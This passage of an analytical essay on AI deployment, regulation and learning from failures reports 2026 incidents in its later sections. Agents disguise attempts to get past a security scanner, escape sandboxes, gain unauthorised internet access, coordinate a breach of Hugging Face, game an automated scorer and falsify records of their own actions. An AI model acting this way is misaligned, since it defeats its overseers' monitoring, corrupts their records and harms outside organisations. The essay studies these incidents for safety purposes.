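### Whether regulation ends a safety race

Narayanan and Kapoor consider it common for companies to race each other at the expense of safety, as American steamboat operators, mine owners, meatpackers, garment makers and early aviation companies did. In each industry, customers or workers couldn't easily judge a company's safety, so companies gained from neglecting it while others suffered the accidents. The races ended once regulators made companies bear the cost through inspections, liability or labelling. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend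 separate rules for each industry that uses AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main AI example is self-driving cars. Besides contrasting Waymo with Cruise, they point to Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit after running it with a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla, often accused of using its customers as testers, faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor say regulators played a small but helpful part, chiefly because they could revoke a licence. Cruise's loss of its licence does show how a careless company can lose its place in the race, but four companies are too few to establish that safety causes commercial success, and Tesla's fate was undecided when the two wrote.

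The older examples support the claim that regulation works, but they also show how long it can take. Robert Fulton began running a commercial steamboat in 1807. Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838 and an effective one only in 1852, after boiler explosions had killed a great many passengers. Boiler explosions, like car crashes, were self-contained harms, so Americans could still fix the problem decades later.

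Narayanan and Kapoor use social media as an example of a race that went badly. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, whose harms are hard to prove. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media, and for the second kind they recommend gathering evidence early.

Their argument extends to states only with two large exclusions. They leave out military AI, which they think needs separate analysis, and they treat cyberattacks on other countries as misuse rather than as part of a race. That leaves accidents with civilian AI. A country that regulates these badly will mostly hurt its own people, so it has no obvious reason to race. They compare this with nuclear energy. States raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because people living near a reactor would suffer if it failed.

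This argument is good for medical software or self-driving lorries, but much weaker for the harms at issue here, because they don't stay inside one country. A model stolen in California or a pathogen designed with an AI system can help attackers anywhere. Even nuclear accidents can cross borders, as when radioactive material from Chernobyl reached other European countries in 1986. The same model can find security flaws for a hospital's security team and for an army, so governments may treat civilian progress as military progress.

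States also have no government above them that could make them pay for accidents, which is what ended the race between steamboat operators. Treaties can partly substitute for one. But the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention that banned such weapons, and the convention had no inspections.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that talk of an arms race with China hadn't clearly slowed regulation in either country. They noted that American state legislatures had considered about 700 AI bills in 2024 alone. At the federal level, however, Anthropic said in its February 2026 announcement that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Rivalry between countries therefore affects what a developer considers possible. It probably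 would even if companies released nothing, although a successful public product makes it easier for a foreign government to see that it is behind.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Competition affects how quickly people have to act, but they may be unable to act at all if power is entrenched, meaning that those who benefit from a technology have enough economic or political influence to block its later correction. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

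Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology early in its life, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other technologies, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it has become expensive, difficult and slow. He doubted that better forecasting would solve this dilemma, and recommended choosing technologies whose faults people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. This is close to the view that release should depend on how reversible the harm is.

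Leaded petrol shows how strong entrenchment can be. In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale in 1923. Within about a year, some workers making the additive had died of lead poisoning, and in 1925 public health experts warned that exhaust fumes could slowly poison the public. A government committee still found no good grounds for a ban, and manufacturers designed engines around the fuel for half a century. American regulators started to phase it out in the 1970s and finished in 1996. In 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars.

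In this case people foresaw the harm while change was still easy, so ignorance wasn't the only obstacle. The companies that profited already had enough influence to demand a level of proof that nobody could supply. Governments eventually corrected the technology, but they couldn't undo the damage to children who had grown up breathing the fumes.

Iterative deployment can be seen as an attempt to escape Collingridge's dilemma by using a technology early to learn about it early. It succeeds if people learn enough about the technology before they come to depend on it. Suppose a harm becomes clear after three years of use. The release has worked as its defenders hope if customers can still switch to something else. But if businesses had rebuilt their operations around the product after one year, they learn of the harm two years too late to switch easily.

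OpenAI has already dealt with a small case of users depending on a model. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users protested that they had lost something like a friend. The company restored GPT-4o to paying customers within days. Release caused this dependence, since people can't become attached to a model they can't use. But OpenAI was still able to withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, though some customers were unhappy.

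### What the money buys

Deployment also produces revenue, which a company can spend on politics. OpenAI's required disclosures list $260,000 in federal lobbying for 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT, $1.76 million for 2024 and about $3 million for 2025. Older technology companies spend much more. Meta reported over $24 million for 2024, though it could have afforded most of that without selling any AI.

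Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political action committee that wants light regulation of AI, started in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its Federal Election Commission filings list Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among its main donors. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law.

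Some AI money also goes to supporters of regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic also spent about as much on lobbying as OpenAI did in 2025. Deployment therefore enriches people with opposing views about regulation, although opponents of strict rules have so far raised much more.

Spending records show who tried to influence a decision, but not whether they succeeded. In 2024, for example, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. If their opposition contributed to the veto, this is what Collingridge feared, an industry helping to defeat a measure that would have made correction easier. But Newsom said he vetoed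 the bill because it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them in risky ways, and some academics and politicians with no stake in the companies had also objected to it.

New York provides somewhat better evidence. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after negotiating changes that the technology industry had sought. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The industry's influence seems to have weakened the law but did not stop it.

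Industry also loses some political fights outright. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although several large technology companies had supported limiting the states' powers. That vote would be very hard to explain if the companies' wealth had already put them beyond political control.

Investors may become a stronger source of resistance than lobbyists. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion, according to UA.News. The company was worth about $2 trillion on its first day of trading and later about $1.3 trillion, Scripps News reported. Its new shareholders can lose a great deal if it holds back its products. Yet 11 days after the listing, Amodei announced the six-week delay and acknowledged that such setbacks were costly. A longer delay, or one that let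 a rival overtake the company, would be a much harder test of its willingness to hold back.

### Rules that came after the products

Governments have adopted binding rules since AI products became popular, sometimes in response to those products. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act contained no specific duties for developers of general-purpose models. Members of the European Parliament pressed for such duties after ChatGPT appeared, and the final law of 2024 includes them. In this case, a wide release led legislators to strengthen a law before it passed, as defenders of iterative deployment predict.

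The opposition came partly from Mistral, a French developer that the same boom had created. Founded in April 2023, it lobbied against strict duties for general-purpose models. By that November the French, German and Italian governments were arguing that codes of conduct should replace binding rules. They lost most of that argument, but a company less than a year old had won the support of a major government. Entrenchment can therefore begin much faster than it did with leaded petrol.

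On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so older models did get extra time because they were already deployed. In November 2025 the Commission had also proposed postponing separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, after complaints from companies and several governments.

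American states have also regulated AI developers. A year after the veto, California passed a narrower law, SB 53. Like New York's RAISE Act, it requires leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Illinois has adopted a law that requires audits. Anthropic believes its own policy and similar ones helped shape the early laws, so at least some companies used their influence to make regulation easier.

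These laws are strong evidence that deployment doesn't make correction politically impossible, but weaker evidence that correction will be adequate, because most of them require companies to assess and disclose risks, and few let a regulator stop a release. Mowshowitz doubts that required risk reports will constrain a company that wants to evade them. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Congress could still override the state laws, however, and the companies will keep spending money to influence that decision.

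Political entrenchment is also easier to reverse than the spread of a capability. A legislature can repeal a bad law, raise a fine or limit campaign spending if enough voters want it to, and a company can restore a pledge that it dropped. These reversals take time, which matters most if AI is advancing quickly. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also require a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A recall can take a hosted chatbot off the market, even a very profitable one, but it can't retrieve copies of published weights.

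## Whether early failures teach enough to offset the harm

Stolen capabilities, hurried rivals and entrenched power defeat the case for a release only if they outweigh what people learn from the release. In 2026 OpenAI published unusually detailed accounts of its own failures, and outside researchers investigated one of those failures. These accounts let us check what the company learned, how long it took and whether the same failures recurred.

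### A fault that internal use revealed

The best recent evidence for learning comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). OpenAI had built a model that could work by itself for very long periods and let some staff use it under monitoring. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it, and OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this.

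In one case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised its next attempt and wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so to get past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable alone, and many safety controls check only one step at a time.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to keep following its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews a whole session and can interrupt it. It then gave staff limited access again and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks. OpenAI also found that doing better on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

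The evidence that the repair worked is weaker than the evidence of the fault. OpenAI checked the monitor by replaying a small set of earlier sessions, which it couldn't reproduce exactly. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged the misses minor. But one missed command would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine if it hadn't timed out.

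The first footnote describes a public disclosure that OpenAI could not undo. The model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a better method. OpenAI had told it to share the result only on the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions asked entrants to post publicly, so the model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted the result. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cited it, including one that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 submitted while another company was testing that model.

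This harm was trivial, and the other contestants probably welcomed it. The footnote is useful because it shows that a fault can be fixed while its effect remains. OpenAI could change the model and its safeguards, but it couldn't make anyone forget the method. If the model had posted a way to attack hospital computers, OpenAI could have learned the same lesson and closed the posting just as quickly, but attackers would still have had the method.

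### The breach of Hugging Face

On the day OpenAI published that report, its investigators connected the company's own agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) give the sequence:

- **May:** Agents in training runs left messages for one another, although OpenAI meant them to work separately, and reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this late in the month.
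- **27 June:** A security alert led staff to the agents' message board. They decided that the test could continue.
- **5 to 8 July:** After the agents' activity had knocked out a shared service, OpenAI closed a known security hole and rebuilt the service. By 8 July the agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face, which announced a breach on 16 July.
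- **19 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to discover what its agents had been doing.

OpenAI therefore had signs of the problem more than six weeks before the breach. The leaders of the July repair didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. They fixed the security hole and removed exposed passwords, but did not correct the agents' tendency to look for others.

OpenAI had also learned how to reduce the danger, but had not applied the lesson where the danger was greatest. It monitored most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs, but not these tests. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the instructions and software surrounding the public version of ChatGPT could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in such a test.

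In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the breach for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many were stuck on tasks that turned out to be impossible. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it.

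The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators examined contained small falsifications. Of everything the agents did, this comes closest to damaging people's ability to learn from failures, because investigators rely on such records to work out what went wrong. If a system could falsify its records thoroughly, people would suffer the failure without learning from it. In July the falsifications were tests, and those the investigators found were easy to notice.

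Most of the other damage looks self-contained. Hugging Face can replace stolen passwords and repair its servers. But the agents also downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Deleting the dataset wouldn't delete any copies other people had made.

### What happened again

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot". It paused part of the training of models intended for release, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and moved staff to security and safety. It also began requiring monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. That rule addresses the mistake of 27 June.

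In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April. Those breaches happened before OpenAI published its lesson, so they aren't evidence that Anthropic ignored it. But Anthropic disclosed them only at the end of July, which shows that a failure can go unreported for months.

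The events of September are a better test. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around limits on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other work in which its most capable models used tools. Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

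| Episode | What it repeated | What was different |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Internet access without permission, and a message board | Agents used new routes after OpenAI had closed an old one |
| 11 to 13 July | The same | Hundreds of agents together attacked an outside company |
| 20 September | Internet access without permission | OpenAI stopped the run |
| Tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | Going beyond authorised limits | OpenAI found the problem before release |

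The behaviour kept recurring in new ways, as one would expect if OpenAI had fixed particular weaknesses without removing its models' tendency to look for them. The company's response did improve: staff let a test continue in June, but stopped a run in September and withheld a model. On this small sample, OpenAI seems to have learned faster how to contain these failures than how to prevent them. Containment is valuable, but it protects people only from failures that develop slowly enough for staff to intervene.

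### The time from failure to fix

Early failures make later systems safer only if people fix problems before systems become much more capable. The July report on long-running models doesn't help measure how quickly problems are fixed, because OpenAI gives no date for its pause. In the Hugging Face sequence, agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and OpenAI announced its stricter rules on 26 August, 92 days later.

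One rough measure of capability is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, as METR estimates it. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, described this length as quadrupling roughly every year in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). At that rate, it would have grown during the 92 days by a factor of

$$4^{92/365} \approx 1.42.$$

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that the length of tasks AI systems can do has doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, it would have slightly more than doubled between the first trouble and OpenAI's announcement of the new rules. So the systems OpenAI had to control by then may have been able to do tasks 40 to 100 per cent longer than the systems that first caused the trouble could.

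This comparison has serious limits. Doubling the task length doesn't necessarily double the danger, and a trend across the whole industry is weak evidence about the particular models that OpenAI was training. The result also depends on when timing starts. The repair of 5 July took three days, but it came 40 days after the agents first reached the internet. Timing may also have stopped too early, since announcing a rule doesn't prove that it works, and an agent got around internet limits again 25 days later.

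A company can also slow the growth of its own systems while it repairs them, as OpenAI did in August and September, but its rivals' systems keep improving. This is why Amodei wanted companies and governments to agree on a pace. The dates show that most of the delay came before the repairs began. OpenAI could shorten that part considerably just by passing warnings to the right people.

### Whether harms will grow in plain sight

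Barak's essay is about a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI. The book restates Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try as a gap between the time *before* AI systems could kill everyone and the time *after*. Barak thinks this is too binary. He expects "multiple failures along the way that are growing in magnitude", and thinks people will see them well before any system can cause extinction.

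He gives three reasons. People will give AI systems larger jobs gradually, the way a company promotes an intern, so the lessons from each job only have to apply to the next one. A system pursuing hidden goals would have to conceal them perfectly at every stage, but current systems aren't perfect at anything. There will also be many systems from different companies, so even if most waited for a good moment to act, some would probably act too early and get caught.

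Barak expects current methods of controlling AI to fail at higher levels of capability, and thinks people could explain away one failure after another. Humanity would then have "had many shots and missed them all", which he distinguishes from missing its only shot. Yudkowsky, who regards the whole project as unrepeatable, would see less difference between the two.

The failures of 2026 grew, and people saw them. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the breach, gave her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She wrote that six months before the breach, a typical known case of cheating involved one agent that changed its own tests or opened a forbidden answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days. Cotra had not expected anything like that scale even when the investigation began.

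The breach also bears on a doubt that Daniel Kokotajlo raised in the discussion under Barak's essay. He agreed that progress would be fairly continuous, but thought it would be too fast for an AI system to scheme against its developer, take over the developer's data centre and get caught before another system succeeded. If he had expected several such incidents, he would have thought that people had several chances to learn. In July 2026 agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and OpenAI caught them. This is closer to the incident he described than he seems to have thought likely, but the agents were trying to pass a test and had no plan to keep control of the company.

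That difference limits what developers can learn. In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the breach, described a harder case, in which AI systems can hide their intentions at a much lower level of capability than they need to take over. Researchers can then study only the systems that hide their intentions badly, but they need methods that work on systems that hide them well. The agents of July 2026 were among the easier ones to study. Greenblatt (2026) reported that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and Cotra thinks they could easily have been more secretive if they had tried to fool human investigators. She isn't sure that the next warning will be so clear.

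There is good evidence for Barak's claim that failures will grow and be visible for a while, but it can't show how long this will last. In this prediction, he also treats failures only as evidence, although each one may leave behind a stolen model or a method that others can copy.

### Problems that training hides

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that developers can make failures less visible when they try to correct them. For example, a software executive might pay programmers to reduce the number of error messages on his screen. They might fix some faults but also stop the software from reporting others, so he would see fewer errors while customers had just as much trouble.

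Wentworth thinks the same thing happens when developers train AI on human feedback, where people rate a system's behaviour and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. This training also favours mistakes that the raters overlook. In one experiment, a system that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hold its hand in front of the ball so that it appeared to be grasping it. This result can be explained without supposing that the system wanted to deceive anyone, so Wentworth's point applies to weak systems too.

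He adds that people can learn from a test only if they look for the right thing. In his example, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator, and the inventor shares the plans with everyone without asking whether someone could turn it into a bomb. The generator works perfectly in every test, and the problem becomes clear only after the plans have spread everywhere. More testing of the same kind wouldn't help, because it wouldn't reveal the danger, and nobody can take the plans back.

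A commenter replied that Wentworth wrongly treats trial and error as either working or failing. Training on feedback fixes some problems and hides others, so it might improve people's chances up to some level of difficulty. Wentworth answered that companies will fix visible problems anyway because their customers complain, so extra research on these methods matters only in the few cases where a little more would change the outcome. He put the probability that trial and error fails for very advanced AI close to 1. The commenter found this confidence unjustified, and examples like the ball and the generator do support the possibility of hidden problems much better than the near-certainty of failure.

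Another commenter put the problem better by suggesting a comparison between the number of attempts developers need and the number they will get before a deadline. Developers might need 12 rounds of failure and correction to make a certain kind of system safe. If they have time for 20, a few hidden problems won't matter much, but if they have time for only 10, they will run out of time even if they make good progress in every round.

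OpenAI's investigation offers some evidence for each side. The company found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, and that during one run they tried more and more often to get at hidden files and test the limits of their environment. Feedback had strengthened a problem that the people running the training didn't see at the time, but they found it afterwards by reading the agents' reasoning. OpenAI now plans to train models to stop safely when a task is impossible, and to reward how they complete a task as well as the result.

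Falling rates of bad behaviour are ambiguous. Astra, for example, never went after the decoy targets in OpenAI's tests. This could mean that the repair worked, or that the model behaved well only in situations resembling its training. A commenter on Barak's essay predicted that observed misbehaviour would fall to zero and look like progress. The trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that good results for one model don't guarantee good results for its successor, although OpenAI's tests did catch the problem.

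### Whether preventing small failures makes a large one worse

Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne, three philosophers, go further and argue that safety measures themselves may be dangerous. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, ask us to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. At four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so giving it to her turns a broken ankle into a death. The argument about AI has four premises:

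1. A safety failure will certainly happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, since most people will reject the conclusion and must then decide which premise is false. They define a failure as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, so the breach of Hugging Face doesn't count.

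Some invented numbers show how much depends on certainty. Suppose that the damage from a first failure doubles every year, and that a safety measure delays the failure by three years. The failure is then eight times as bad. If the measure also has a chance $q$ of preventing any failure at all, the expected damage is

$$8(1-q)$$

times what it would have been. The measure does more good than harm only if $q$ is above 87.5 per cent. This is a demanding standard, but if the measure delays the failure without letting AI become more powerful, any chance of prevention is enough. A pause in training can do this. Chalk can't, because it helps the climber only by letting her go on climbing.

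Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists think safety can improve faster than danger grows. Others would reduce the damage from a failure. A third group considers what happens after the first failure, and some in this group argue that a serious one would teach people to be more careful. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people, that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction, and that even a brief period in which danger outpaces safety could be disastrous.

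Cappelen and colleagues' answer to the reply about learning is their weakest. They say that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse, so looking at many climbs changes nothing. This assumes that the climbs don't affect one another, whereas anyone who appeals to learning claims that the first fall changes what happens on the second climb. Cappelen and colleagues accept that they have no conclusive argument against someone who thinks a large enough failure would end all climbing, but they doubt that people would react so sensibly.

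Their argument gives defenders of iterative deployment some uncomfortable support. If failures are inevitable, it is better to have them early, while systems are weak. But this holds only if early failures don't make later ones more likely. A climber who breaks her wrist at four feet and then climbs again may be worse off than if somebody had helped her down. Cappelen and colleagues accept that the calculation changes for nuclear power if one accident can trigger others. The same is true of AI failures that raise later risk, so people have good reason to prevent even small failures of this kind.

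The argument also gives reason for caution about repairs. OpenAI built new monitors and then restored its staff's access to the long-running model. Such monitors make people safer if they stop large failures as well as small ones. If they stop only small ones, they give the company confidence to build stronger systems without protecting anyone from the failure that matters most.

### What to record

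A public record of failures and repairs could show which of these is happening. METR has asked AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. To compare learning with lasting harm, each entry would need:

- the dates when the failure began, when somebody noticed it and when the developer finished the repair;
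- the cause, described well enough for others to recognise the same fault in a later model;
- how the repaired system did on tests that the developer had not used to train it;
- the amount of use in which the failure occurred;
- anything that nobody could take back, such as copied data, published methods or stolen weights.

A company that runs ten times as many agents will probably see more failures even if each agent is safer. Better monitoring also reveals more failures, so a rising count could be a good sign at first. A fall in serious failures per hour of use would be better evidence of improvement than a change in the total count, especially if outside evaluators also found fewer serious failures in tests the developer had never seen.

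A clean test record is strong evidence only if the sample is large. If a fault doesn't recur in 1,000 independent test sessions, we can be 95 per cent confident only that it occurs in fewer than about 3 sessions in 1,000. A company running a million sessions a month could still have up to about 3,000 failures a month. That might be tolerable for bad advice, but not for attempts to break into other companies.

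Outsiders would have to check the record. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and saw about 1,300 transcripts, but their remit did not cover the company's safeguards or planned repairs, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators stood by their conclusions, but acknowledged that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders had affected some drafting and redaction decisions. A law requiring companies to admit investigators would reduce that concern.

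Those entries would give rough values for both sides of the inequality between learning and added risk. Learning would be outpacing lasting harm if known faults stopped returning as models grew stronger, developers noticed new faults sooner, and irreversible harms contributed little to later failures. If the same faults kept returning while more stolen models and attack methods accumulated, lasting harm would probably be outpacing learning, even if developers closed each incident quickly. The failures of 2026 are too few to settle this. OpenAI noticed and contained the September failure much better than the earlier ones, but the fault came back within a month of the new rules.
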